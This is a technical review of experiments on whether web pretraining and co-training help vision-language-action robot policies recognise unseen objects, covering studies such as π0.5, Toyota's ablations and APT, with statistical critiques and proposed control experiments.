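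The studies differ in how they trained policies and which models they tested, and the choice of models probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each simulator, while Ye and colleagues trained one policy on all their benchmarks, which may favor a backbone that can learn from more varied data. Ye and colleagues tested four pretrained models, three of them successive generations of Qwen, but did not test PaliGemma or KosMos-2, the models that did not fit the ranking in VLM4VLA. The two studies agree fairly well on the Qwen models. In VLM4VLA, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL beat both Qwen2.5-VL models on Simpler-Bridge by 8 to 12 points. Newer versions of one VLM therefore seem to help somewhat, but comparisons across families are much less predictable.

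A comparison on real robots supports the same conclusion. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) tested PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 in the same policy design and found that larger backbones weren't uniformly better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only the policy with PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt.

Training a VLM further on questions about robot scenes doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training, including pointing at locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot episodes. Training on one dataset raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on that dataset's own test by 60%, but on CALVIN every modified model did about as well as the original or slightly worse. Lin and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the benchmark. Most kinds of question answering helped on the long LIBERO tasks, by up to 4 points, but most hurt on Simpler-Bridge,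 by up to 8. Training on locating named objects was the most reliable. Small updates to the VLM also worked better than retraining all its weights, which suggests that heavy extra training damages something the policy needs.

None of this is good evidence against concept transfer. Question-answering benchmarks test whether a VLM can recognise thousands of things, but Simpler-Bridge requires the policy to recognise only a handful of objects, and the demonstrations were recorded in the same kind of setting. Being able to recognise a funnel, for example, doesn't improve the score there. A fair test of a stronger VLM would use concepts that it can recognise, that the weaker VLM can't, and that don't appear in the demonstrations.

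### Freezing one part

Zhang and colleagues also froze the vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns pixels into features, and trained everything else. On CALVIN, the score fell from 3.86 to 2.86 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, from 4.06 to 2.82 for the 7B version, and from 3.51 to 0.50 for PaliGemma. On Simpler-Bridge it fell by 21 to 42 points. Higher image resolution didn't help. Freezing the word embeddings, which turn each token of the instruction into numbers, made almost no difference.

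The paper concludes that the vision encoder is the bottleneck and that the language part is less critical. The experiment supports the claim about vision well, but the claim about language goes further than what was tested. Word embeddings are only the input layer of the language model, and the billions of weights that process the instruction together with the image kept training in every run, so the study doesn't show what freezing them would do.

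With PaliGemma's vision encoder frozen and every other part pretrained, the policy scored 0.50 on CALVIN, less than half the 1.13 it scored when trained from scratch. Web-trained visual features can therefore be worse than none if training on robot data can't change them. This suggests that much of pretraining's value comes from giving the encoder a good starting point for further training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vision encoder needs adapting because simulated images differ from the photographs it was trained on. They first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict the actions in the real-world Bridge demonstrations, then built a policy with the encoder frozen. The policy scored 45.7% on Simpler-Bridge if the encoder had been trained in the first stage. If only the language model had been trained, it scored 28.0%, about the same as without the extra stage (27.6%). The images in that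 stage were real, so the encoder seems to have needed information about control. However, the policy was later trained on the same Bridge data, so the extra stage mostly restored the robot training that freezing had removed. A policy whose encoder was never frozen scored 56.3% without the extra stage.

*VITA-VLA* (2025) also concludes that the VLM has to be fine-tuned, after trying to train only the action module with the VLM frozen. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) instead keeps part of the vision encoder frozen to protect what it learned from the web. These aims are compatible, because a policy may need new visual features for grasping and the pretrained ones for recognising things that no demonstration shows.

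### Backbones trained without captions

Testing an image-only backbone can show how much of the benefit depends on learning from pictures and words together. Little of it seems to for ordinary manipulation.

In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared vision networks that were each trained on 241,000 images and no text. They froze each network and trained a small policy on top with 25 demonstrations per task. The best networks were usually those whose attention picked out whole objects, and for the leading training methods this ability correlated with success on the robot tasks at 0.72. A network can learn to separate objects from backgrounds without learning the objects' names. In *Patch Policy* (2026), the best frozen encoders tested were DINOv2 and WebSSL, both trained on images alone. The paper suggests that vision-language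 training was less useful because the tasks depended more on spatial reasoning than on language.

Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with a VLM. Using the same training objectives, they built one policy on DINOv2, with a separate text encoder for the instruction, and another on the VLM Qwen3.5 2B. On LIBERO, the DINOv2 policy scored 96.3% and the VLM policy 96.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout, wording and other conditions, they scored 70% and 81%. That gap could reflect image-text training, but the VLM is also more than six times as large and connects to the action expert differently. Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

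In the same study, a policy with a backbone from the video generator Wan reached about 97.5% on LIBERO with pretrained weights, so a policy doesn't need a VLM to benefit from web pretraining. On the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, the version of the Wan policy with the highest overall score reached 92.6%, compared with 71.7% for the policy built on Qwen3.5. If the VLM's main contribution were a better understanding of language, one would expect the Qwen3.5 policy to score higher. But a policy that ignores the wording also passes this test, and video generators like Wan are also exposed to language because they learn from captioned clips.

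Even DINOv2 is a weaker control than it seems. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025), which doesn't involve robots, connected separately trained vision encoders to language models through a small layer. After training on some labels, the combined models could partly handle labels left out of that training, even when the vision encoder had never seen text. The proposed explanation is that image-only networks and language models arrange concepts in partly similar ways, so a connection learned for familiar concepts carries over to others. Robot demonstrations also pair images with words, so they could teach a policy such a connection. If a policy built from DINOv2 and a pretrained language model found a funnel, and its demonstrations had never included one, it might still be using web knowledge that the vision encoder had learned from images and the language model from text.

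None of these studies includes a backbone pretrained on text alone or tests an image-only or video-pretrained backbone on concepts missing from the demonstrations. Such comparisons may exist elsewhere, but these studies leave the question about concepts open.

### A run that would isolate the concept

The easiest improvement would be to combine two experiments that Ye and colleagues have done separately. In one of their real-robot tasks, an arm sorts waste into bins by category. The Qwen3-VL policy succeeded in 87.5% of trials with familiar objects and 85.0% with new ones. They didn't repeat this test with random weights or another VLM. If a policy built on a weaker backbone sorted familiar objects as well as the Qwen3-VL policy but new ones much worse, that would be good evidence that knowledge of categories came from pretraining.

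A stricter design would keep the visual features and the ease of training identical, and change only which word goes with which object. The experimenter would:

1. Make two copies of one VLM and train both briefly on captioned pictures of garlic presses and funnels, using made-up names. In copy A, "dax" means the garlic press and "fep" the funnel. In copy B, the names are swapped.
2. Check that each copy can point to the right object in a new picture when given its name.
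3. Train both copies on the same demonstrations, which contain neither object and neither name.
4. Put both objects on a table with other unfamiliar things, and tell each robot to pick up the dax.

If names transfer, the first robot should reach for the garlic press and the second for the funnel. Both policies saw the same images, words and robot episodes, so a consistent difference could only come from the captions. Scoring the choice of object separately from the grasp would keep the number of trials manageable. If the first robot reached for the garlic press in 30 of 45 trials and the second in 8 of 45, the difference would be 49 percentage points, with a margin of error of 18. The experimenter should still train each version more than once.

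This run would show that a policy can act on a name it learned only from captions, but not that RT-2 learned about hearts that way. To test that, the experimenter would have to pretrain RT-2's VLM again without any captioned hearts, then compare the resulting policy with the original on hearts and on familiar cans. The comparison would be unreliable if the filter missed too many captioned hearts.

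## Leaving web data out of robot training

Few developers can repeat a VLM's pretraining, but all of them choose the data for the robot training that follows. The most common web-data ablation therefore removes web data (captions, questions and object locations) only from that later mixture. Both versions of the policy still start from the same web-pretrained VLM, so the ablation measures what continued exposure to web data adds, not the full contribution of web knowledge.

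### Three answers from π0.5

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without web data and compared the versions in three ways. They trained the full version on web data in both stages, first for 280,000 steps alongside data from many kinds of robot, then for 80,000 steps to specialise it for household work.

The first comparison used four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each policy had ten trials per chore and earned points for completed steps. In the drawer task, for example, picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer were worth one point each. Removing web data made no statistically significant difference to the average score.

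The version without web data did significantly worse in the second comparison, the language-following test with a funnel, a pill bottle and three other unseen categories. Black and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart but don't state the size of the drop in the text.

The third comparison tested planning. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces the movements for it. To test the choice of subtask separately, the team had different models choose the subtasks while the full π0.5 always carried out the movements. When the version without web data chose the subtasks, the robot again did significantly worse.

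Much of the disagreement arises because some chores require more recognition than others. A laundry trial starts with one garment on the floor, and the robot can put it in the basket without knowing what it is called. The drawer task can involve almost any small household item. In Black and colleagues' breakdown by chore, removing web data lowered the drawer score substantially but had little effect on the dishes score.

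An average over four chores can easily hide a loss on one of them. Suppose scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 40 trials per policy, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 13 points. If web data added 40 points to the drawer task and nothing to the others, the average would rise by only 10 points, and the test would probably not detect the difference. So "no significant difference" here doesn't mean that web data had no effect on household work.

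The first comparison is harder to reconcile with the third, because both used the same four chores. In the first, the version without web data presumably chose its own subtasks, so poor choices should have lowered its score there too. Chance could explain the discrepancy, because even if the true effects are similar, one result can fall just short of statistical significance and the other just beyond it.

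Another possible reason is that the third comparison put the substitute models at a disadvantage. The full π0.5 wrote subtasks for itself, while every substitute wrote them for a policy that had been trained separately. This might also help explain why the full model did better than a human expert who chose the subtasks. A fairer control would be to train the full model a second time and use that copy only to choose subtasks for the original. If the copy also did worse than the original did by itself, some of the loss would be unrelated to web data.

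The same experiment shows that web knowledge isn't enough to choose subtasks well. GPT-4 did worst of all the models, even with a description of the task and a list of the most common subtask labels. It presumably knew more about household objects than π0.5 did, but it had never trained on the robot's data. The second-best system was trained on subtasks but wrote none when it ran. It did better than the robot that followed subtasks from a model trained without web data, which suggests that a poor subtask can be worse than none.

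### Adding one kind of data at a time

Lin and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran a much larger set of comparisons, published in February 2026. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. The policies start from PaliGemma 2, and the baseline then trains only on the target robot's movements. The other policies add one kind of data on one of three schedules:

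1. Mix the added data with the robot data in a single phase.
2. Train on the added data first, then on robot data alone.
3. Train on the added data first, then on a mixture of both.

The simulated tests cover 13 familiar tasks and 8 unseen ones. Each policy attempts every task 50 times under normal conditions and 50 times with changes to the lighting, textures, colours and camera. The scenes allow more than one task, so a policy has to use the instruction to select the right one. The eight unseen tasks give 400 trials per condition, which keeps the margin of error on the difference between two policies' success rates below about 7 percentage points.

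On the real robot, each policy had 45 trials in each of three language settings: familiar objects, reworded instructions and unseen objects. The margin here can be as large as 20 points. The score is also less specific than a language-following rate, because a robot earns a quarter of the marks for getting within 10 cm of the right object and the rest for grasping it, bringing it near the destination and placing it correctly.

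Standard vision-language data (the questions about objects and positions from RoboPoint and RefSpatial) improved performance on unseen tasks, under changed appearance and in the language tests. It made no significant difference on familiar tasks. Three other additions had the same pattern of benefits, but the best time to use them differed:

| Added data | Best schedule | Effect of keeping it in the second phase |
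|---|---|---|
| Standard vision-language data | Both phases | Better on unseen tasks and language, especially unseen objects |
| GPT-5's descriptions of videos of people | Both phases | Better on language, especially unseen objects |
| Descriptions of the robot's own episodes | First phase only | No further benefit |
| Demonstrations from other robots | First phase only | Negligible further benefit for language |

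The data in the first and third rows both make the policy practise producing text about images, but only the vision-language data show it objects and scenes that the robot data lack. The benefit seems to depend on what the added images and words contain, because if practising text were enough, the descriptions of the policy's own episodes should have helped in the second phase too.

Better language following does not necessarily come from web knowledge. Demonstrations from other robots improved scores on the language tests, even though they contain instructions, objects and movements but no ordinary web captions. Lin and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations teach general visual and behavioural features early on, after which the policy does better by specialising in its own robot.

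The result for familiar tasks partly reflects the mix of training data the team chose. In trial runs, a larger share of vision-language data hurt performance on familiar tasks, and too small a share lost some of the benefit elsewhere. The team settled on one vision-language example for every nine robot examples because this mix preserved performance on familiar tasks. A developer who uses a much larger share may see that performance drop.

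The "unseen objects" setting also includes new instances of familiar kinds of object. Its instructions name a penguin doll, a light bulb and a screwdriver, but at least 13 of the 45 ask the robot to pick up a can, cup, brush, fork, spoon or cleaning tool, all of which are also named in the test with familiar objects. The demonstrations could have taught the policy to recognise these. A separate score for the penguin doll and the other unseen categories would be much better evidence of knowledge gained from web data.

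Training the VLM to predict the robot's movements as discrete tokens made the policy worse at unseen tasks, even when vision-language data was included. Black and colleagues credit such tokens with much of π0.5's ability to follow instructions, so the effect may depend on the architecture or the amount of robot data. Lin and colleagues did find that adding movement tokens from other robots improved the policy compared with using tokens from the target robot alone.

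### The final model's headline numbers

Combining all four useful kinds of data gave Lin and colleagues their best policy. It succeeded in 72.6% of trials on the unseen simulated tasks and completed an average of 69.4% of the steps in the real language tests. They describe these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over the baseline, but the text doesn't specify whether those are relative increases or percentage points. The difference is considerable:

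| | Final model | Baseline if the increase is relative | Baseline if it is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen simulated tasks | 72.6% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
| Real language tests | 69.4% | 47.8% | 24.1% |

A footnote calls the figures "improvement rates", which suggests relative increases. On that reading, the gains are about 19 and 22 percentage points.

Neither gain measures the effect of web data alone, because the final model also trains on other robots' demonstrations and on GPT-5's descriptions of robot episodes and human videos. The same problem affects the team's fine-tuning test on three long tasks, in which the final model completed 90.2% of the steps. The baseline often failed because its movements were imprecise, for example when aligning a cap with a bottle. Other robots' demonstrations could well account for that difference.

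### What the backbones can still answer

Lin and colleagues also took the VLM out of each trained policy and ran it on standard vision-language tests. The table shows results from four of these tests. GQA consists of questions about photographs, SEED-Bench and MMBench are multiple-choice tests, and MME's perception score is a points total.

| VLM | GQA | SEED-Bench | MMBench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
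| Original PaliGemma 2 | 31.7% | 24% | 1% | 702 |
| PaliGemma 2 tuned to follow instructions | 59.8% | 70% | 68% | 1,449 |
| After robot data only | 0.1% | 3% | 0% | 194 |
| With vision-language data | 57.7% | 49% | 26% | 88 |
| With other robots' demonstrations | 0.0% | 1% | 0% | 114 |
| With descriptions of human videos | 0.0% | 9% | 7% | 105 |
| Final model | 58.0% | 63% | 56% | 1,320 |

After training on robot data alone, the VLM could no longer produce usable language. Lin and colleagues conclude that this training erodes the understanding of images and language that the VLM acquired in pretraining. That may be true, but these scores mainly show that the model stopped giving answers in the expected form. SEED-Bench questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model scored 3%. The original PaliGemma 2 scored only 1% on MMBench, even though it hadn't lost anything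 it learned in pretraining.

A policy can move an arm without producing text. The network that generates the movements uses the VLM's internal features, which may still distinguish a light bulb from a screwdriver when the text output is useless. The benchmarks can't show whether the features have lost that distinction or only the text output has degraded.

The benchmark scores also don't track the robot results very closely. Demonstrations from other robots and descriptions of human videos both improved performance on the real language tests, yet the VLMs from those policies scored close to zero on the benchmarks. The final model does well on both the benchmarks and the robot tests, but this doesn't show that better benchmark scores caused its success.

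The row for vision-language data shows that co-training can add to a VLM's abilities as well as preserve them. That policy's VLM beat the original by 26 percentage points on GQA, so it must have learned something new, if only how to answer such questions. But it did far worse than the original on MME.

### Extra training can look like extra knowledge

Adding web data often increases the amount of training as well. Lin and colleagues noticed this problem when they tested latent actions, which are codes for the changes between video frames. One network compresses each change into eight symbols, and a second network predicts the features of later frames from the earlier frames and those symbols. The policy then learns to predict the symbols from an image and an instruction, so it can train on videos of people, which have no recorded robot movements.

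Latent-action training improved performance on unseen tasks when it was a separate first phase, but not when it was mixed into a single training phase. The team suspected that the improvement came from the additional computation. To check, they compared two policies with much more training and data. Both trained on all the robot data and then on the target robot's data, but one started with an additional phase of latent-action training. The policy with the additional phase performed no better.

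This result makes the original gain doubtful, but it doesn't show that computation caused it. The comparison policies had also trained on other robots' demonstrations, which may teach the same things as latent actions, but better. In another experiment, latent-action training helped when the target robot had little data, and the benefit shrank as the data grew. One would expect this if the videos contained useful information that the added robot data made redundant. A cleaner control would train the original baseline for twice as many steps on the same data.

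The comparisons of vision-language data raise the same concern. Each phase runs for 200,000 steps, normally with 128 examples per step, so a policy with two phases appears to get twice as much training as the baseline. The published settings imply these totals:

| Schedule | Vision-language examples | Robot examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 0 | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |
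| Single mixed phase | 2.6 million | 23.0 million | 25.6 million |
| Vision-language data, then robot data | 25.6 million | 25.6 million | 51.2 million |
| Vision-language data, then a mixture | 28.2 million | 23.0 million | 51.2 million |

Comparing the first row with the third or fourth mixes the effect of the data with the effect of longer training. But the first two rows have the same total amount of training, as do the last two, so extra computation can't explain the improvements Lin and colleagues report within each pair. The single mixed phase beat robot data alone despite including 10% fewer robot examples, and keeping vision-language data in the second phase beat dropping it.

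Training on more examples could explain part of the final model's lead. The model was trained with larger batches, and the first two of its three phases alone process 128 million examples, five times the baseline's total.

Anyone planning a similar ablation has to decide what to do with the training time that the web data would have taken. Suppose a policy trains for 200,000 steps and half of each batch comes from the web. A version trained for 200,000 steps on robot data alone gets twice as many robot examples, which may help it master movements but may also make it forget more. A version trained on robot data for 100,000 steps gets the same number of robot examples but half the computation. If the policy with web data outperforms both, neither the first version's extra forgetting nor the second's reduced computation is enough to explain the advantage on its own. A developer who trains only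 one of these versions can't rule out both explanations. The choice matters less when the web share is 10%, as in Toyota's mixtures, than when it is at least a third, as in RT-2's.

### Whether co-training teaches or preserves

Even a fair comparison does not show whether the web examples taught the policy about light bulbs or kept it from forgetting what PaliGemma 2 already knew. Lin and colleagues favour reduced forgetting as the explanation for the second-phase gain, and their schedules give this some support.

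In the first phase, the policy processes 25.6 million examples from a collection of 28.2 million question-answer pairs. That is nearly one pass through the collection, or several if each example contains all the questions about an image. The second phase adds only 2.6 million examples from the same collection, so most of its benefit probably comes from keeping knowledge the policy already had, perhaps some from the first phase and some from the original VLM.

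The gain from the first phase alone suggests that vision-language data teaches the policy something new, because the robot-only phase that follows has none of that data to prevent forgetting. However, this is one of the comparisons in which the better policy also had twice as much training. The first phase might also make concepts the VLM had already learned harder for later training to change.

Another way to test for forgetting is to protect the old weights without adding any data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) does this in VLAct, a VLM trained further on data from many robots and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. Freezing the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers during the multi-robot training improved later performance by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus and by 3.4% on tasks for a two-armed AgileX robot. Freezing weights can't teach the model the name of a new object,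 so less forgetting is the obvious explanation for the improvement. Having fewer weights to train may also have reduced overfitting to the robot data.

VLAct's developers also mixed image captions into the robot training. They compared several kinds of vision-language data and found that captions helped most, which they attribute to the captions' detail about objects, attributes and positions. *Beyond Data Scaling* also describes dropping the captions before fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping them through the end of training. Lin and colleagues used questions designed for robotics and didn't systematically compare types of vision-language data. If removing one collection changes nothing, a different collection might still have helped.

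If co-training mainly prevents forgetting, it should help less when the robot data are varied enough to keep the VLM's knowledge in use. *Open X-Embodiment* offers this explanation for its finding that co-training made little difference. The results from π0.5 fit this explanation less well, since its robot data came from many homes and several kinds of robot, yet removing web data still hurt performance on unseen categories. Perhaps varied robot data preserve the VLM's knowledge of common objects but do little to preserve its knowledge of objects that robots rarely handle, such as funnels and safety goggles.

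A developer could test this directly by filtering the web data. For the funnel test, the developer would train three versions of the policy on the same demonstrations, each for the same number of steps:

- one with no web data;
- one with web data from which a search has removed every funnel, in images and in text;
- one with the same amount of web data, including funnels.

If the second version finds the funnel as reliably as the third, the policy didn't need the funnel examples during robot training. If the second also clearly beats the first, general exposure to web data must have helped the policy keep or use what the VLM had learned earlier. If only the third succeeds, the funnel examples made the difference. Asking the original VLM to point to a funnel would then help show whether those examples taught the concept or refreshed it.

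## Varying the robot demonstrations instead

A robot that finds a funnel may succeed because its demonstrations were varied, even if none of them included a funnel. A policy trained with hundreds of objects in many homes may have learned to handle unfamiliar ones in general. To test this explanation, a developer keeps the web data fixed and varies the demonstrations. If the policy then gets better at finding funnels, the improvement can't have come from additional web data.

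### More homes

Black and colleagues ran this test with π0.5, using the mobile robot's recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. The full training would have taken too much computation to repeat six times, so they trained one model on data from other robots and then trained six copies of it for 40,000 steps each, using a different number of locations for each copy. They chose this number of steps so that each copy would see the same number of unique examples.

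They then gave each version the drawer and sink test. With more locations, the robot went for the named object more often and completed the task more often. Scores rose for both the familiar categories and the five unseen ones, but faster for the familiar ones.

The six versions probably trained on no web data after PaliGemma's pretraining. Black and colleagues describe the data for the shared first phase as "robot action prediction data" and mention only the mobile robot's data for the second. But they also credit their "full co-training recipe" for the results, so the six versions may have trained on some web data. Either way, the comparison varies the number of homes and keeps the web source the same, so more web data can't explain the rise on unseen categories.

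The control for the amount of data is doubtful for the smallest version, which uses three locations. The mobile robot's recordings total about 400 hours, so three average locations supply about 12 hours, or roughly 2 million moments if the team recorded at the robot's rate of 50 commands per second. Training for 40,000 steps would use all of them at 52 examples per step, and large policies usually train on bigger batches. Unless those three locations contributed far more than average, this version must have repeated examples. With 53 locations, training could use over 900 examples per step without repeating any, so the later part of the trend is more reliable.

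Adding homes also makes it more likely that a test object appears in the demonstrations. If 1% of homes (an invented figure) yielded a labelled episode with a funnel, the chance of at least one such episode would be 3% with 3 homes and 65% with 104.

If the training data contained no such episodes, adding more homes could still help. Some of the new household items may resemble the test objects. The policy may also become better at working in unfamiliar kitchens, which would help with every object and is consistent with the faster rise on familiar categories. Or it may learn to rely more on the instruction, and so make better use of words that PaliGemma had already learned.

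### Removing the other robots' data

Black and colleagues also trained versions that kept the web data but excluded demonstrations recorded on other robots. One version excluded the recordings from fixed arms in homes. Another excluded the laboratory recordings and the open-source collection. A third excluded all three sources, leaving only the mobile robot's demonstrations and the web data.

All three versions did significantly worse on the household chores, and the third did worst. Language following also dropped significantly, for both familiar and unseen categories. Web data probably made up a larger share of the third version's training than before, but it didn't compensate for the missing demonstrations.

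The location experiment supports the same conclusion. On the household chores, the version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. But policies that skipped the first phase and trained directly on the mobile robot's recordings did significantly worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

These results undermine the inference that a robot's success with an unseen category of object comes from web data. Removing either the web data or other robots' demonstrations made π0.5 worse at finding unseen objects, and removing the data from most of the homes would presumably do the same. Lin and colleagues at Toyota likewise found that other robots' demonstrations improved language following.

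The pattern of losses is better evidence of what web data contribute than the robot's success with a funnel. Removing the web data especially hurt performance on unseen categories, while removing the other robots' data hurt performance on familiar categories too. This suggests that web data help specifically with unfamiliar objects, and that the other robots' demonstrations help the robot follow language more generally.

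### What multitask training adds by itself

Varied demonstrations can make a policy more robust even when the test involves no new words. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* compares two ways to train a policy for a single task. One policy trains only on that task's demonstrations. The other first trains on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data, including demonstrations of 532 tasks that Toyota recorded itself, and is then fine-tuned on the same task's demonstrations.

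Both policies use the same architecture and start with image and text encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They therefore have the same web pretraining, even though the single-task policy is described as trained "from scratch", so the comparison isolates the effect of the robot data fairly well.

On 16 simulated tasks from the varied data, with 200 trials per task, the policy with multitask pretraining was significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 and worse on 1. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera position, it was better on 10 and worse on 1. It also learned new tasks from less data. In simulation, it needed less than 30% of a task's demonstrations to match the single-task policy. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy used 15% of the demonstrations and beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

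The breadth of the pretraining mattered too. The team pretrained on a quarter of Toyota's tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus outside data. When the policies then received 15% of the demonstrations for five new simulated tasks, they completed more of the steps with each addition, and every difference was statistically significant. (A coding error scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller repeat without the error did better under changed appearance, so the reported benefit may be slightly too low.)

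Generalist AI's company report *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) also finds that more robot pretraining raises task success, but it doesn't vary the web data.

Toyota's result is relevant to RT-2's tests with new backgrounds and environments. If varied demonstrations alone can make a policy much less sensitive to its surroundings, success in a new kitchen is weak evidence of web knowledge. The study is less relevant to funnels, because each policy was fine-tuned on one task and no longer needed the instruction to identify it.

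### How demonstrations could unlock web knowledge

A VLM may recognize a funnel, but a policy built on it still has to learn to move the gripper to whatever the instruction names. The policy can fit narrow demonstrations without learning this when the scene alone identifies the task, as in many LIBERO tasks.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, put a limit on how much the instruction can help during training. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $H$ for entropy, which measures uncertainty. Then

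$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\; H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once the policy has the image, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero and the policy gains nothing by reading the instruction. If operators recorded five instructions equally often in that scene, the instruction could reduce uncertainty about the action by up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

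By this argument, the most useful way to vary the demonstrations is to use many different instructions in similar-looking scenes. Demonstrations of one task in each of a thousand homes might not teach a policy to use language, although a thousand scenes are harder to memorise than ten. Once the policy has learned to go to the object named in the instruction, it may also be able to go to objects that appear in the VLM's training data but not in the demonstrations.

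### Training the action expert first

Xu and colleagues tested a related idea by changing how the policy learns from its demonstrations. Their policy combines the VLM Qwen3-VL 2B with an action expert of about 100 million parameters. An untrained expert, they argue, quickly learns to rely on the image alone. APT (action expert pretraining) therefore has two stages:

1. The expert learns to predict movements from images, with the VLM frozen and the instructions hidden. This stage uses half of the robot pretraining data.
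2. New layers give the expert access to the instructions, and the policy trains on all the robot data.

The policy is then fine-tuned on the target task. For simulated pick-and-place, the fine-tuning data is 10,000 episodes with 25 objects. In the test with unseen objects, the robot chooses among four objects, all drawn from ten that don't appear in those episodes, so it can't find the target by ruling out familiar ones.

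| Training | Familiar objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, VLM also trained | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Two stages, VLM also trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| One stage, VLM unchanged | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, VLM unchanged | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |

The policies in the last two rows contain the same VLM, but the one trained in two stages made better use of whatever knowledge the VLM contained about the unseen objects. None of the four versions trained on extra web data, so web co-training can't explain the difference either.

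The evidence for a benefit specific to unseen objects is weaker. When the VLM also trains, two-stage training adds 28 points on unseen objects and 10 on familiar ones, a difference of 18. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 trials per test. If so, the margin of error on the 18-point difference is about 20 points. The two-stage policies may also have had more training, since each stage lasts 100,000 steps.

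The breadth of the demonstrations also seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues skipped the large robot datasets and ran both training stages on the task's own data, the policy did much worse on unseen objects. They conclude that the policy needs varied experience of movement. But one of the large datasets pairs instructions with over 3,000 objects, so training on it may also have taught the policy the names of some "unseen" objects.

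On a real arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. The trials used only two such objects, and the policies differ in their VLM, robot data and action format. Still, π0.5 was co-trained on web data and APT wasn't, so a policy can do well on unseen objects without web co-training.

### Human videos and the breadth of robot training

If broad demonstrations help a policy use knowledge from elsewhere, they might also help it use knowledge from videos of people. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues varied both the demonstrations and the videos in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). People wearing head-mounted cameras recorded 14 hours of video across four tasks, each including something missing from the robot data for that task. The team estimated hand movements from the videos and treated them much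 like a robot's actions.

They fine-tuned π0.5 with and without the videos, alongside robot demonstrations of the most similar task:

| Task | Shown only in the videos | Without videos | With videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New kitchen items | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

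The first two rows give success rates, the third gives the share of objects placed correctly, and the last gives sorting accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%.

The researchers repeated the comparison starting from six models that differed in the breadth of their earlier robot training. The narrowest was the VLM with no robot training. Four more had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the scene-task combinations recorded on the target robots. The broadest was the usual π0.5, which had also trained on other robots' data.

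With no robot training or 25% of the combinations, the videos didn't help. They helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and most with the full π0.5 mixture. This interaction was clearest in the egg task, where broader robot training alone soon stopped improving the score because no robot demonstration showed sorting. With the videos included, the score kept rising as the robot training became broader.

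Applying this to web data has two problems. The full π0.5 mixture also includes web data, so the last increase may not come from the other robots alone. The videos also show movements, and two of the tasks use them to introduce a room rather than a concept, while a caption of a funnel provides neither movements nor a room.

Each experiment used 20 to 40 trials, which also limits the conclusions. The margin of error on the 25-point gain for the dresser is therefore between 20 and 29 points, and a comparison of the gains at two levels of breadth is even less precise. The overall trend across four tasks and six starting points is more convincing than any single comparison.

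Kareer and colleagues also classified the failures. On the dresser task, the videos reduced reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong place for an object, from 62% to 23%. On the egg task, these errors hardly changed (52% to 50%), while clumsy movements fell from 43% to 15%. This weakens the evidence from sorting accuracy that the videos taught the colour rule.

### Crossing the two sources

To find out whether broad demonstrations teach a policy about funnels or help it use what it knows from the web, a developer needs four policies, trained with or without web data and on narrow or broad demonstrations. Suppose the developer measures the language-following rate on five unseen categories, so that guessing scores 20%. These scores are invented:

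| | Narrow demonstrations | Broad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| With web data | 55 | 80 |
| Without web data | ? | 45 |

If the missing score is 20, broad demonstrations add 25 points whether or not the policy has web data. They must then teach something that is useful without it, perhaps through objects that resemble the test objects. If the missing score is 40, broad demonstrations add 25 points with web data but only 5 without:

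$$(80-55)-(45-40)=20.$$

This 20-point interaction would suggest that broad demonstrations mainly help the policy use its web knowledge.

If "narrow" means leaving out the other robots' data, Black and colleagues' language tests cover three of the four combinations, missing only a policy trained without both those data and the web data. The policy trained directly on 104 homes comes close to the missing one, but Black and colleagues report its results only for household chores. None of these studies tests all four combinations on unseen categories, though others may have.

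If the developer removes web data only from co-training, all four policies keep the VLM's knowledge, so a small interaction wouldn't show that this knowledge is unimportant.

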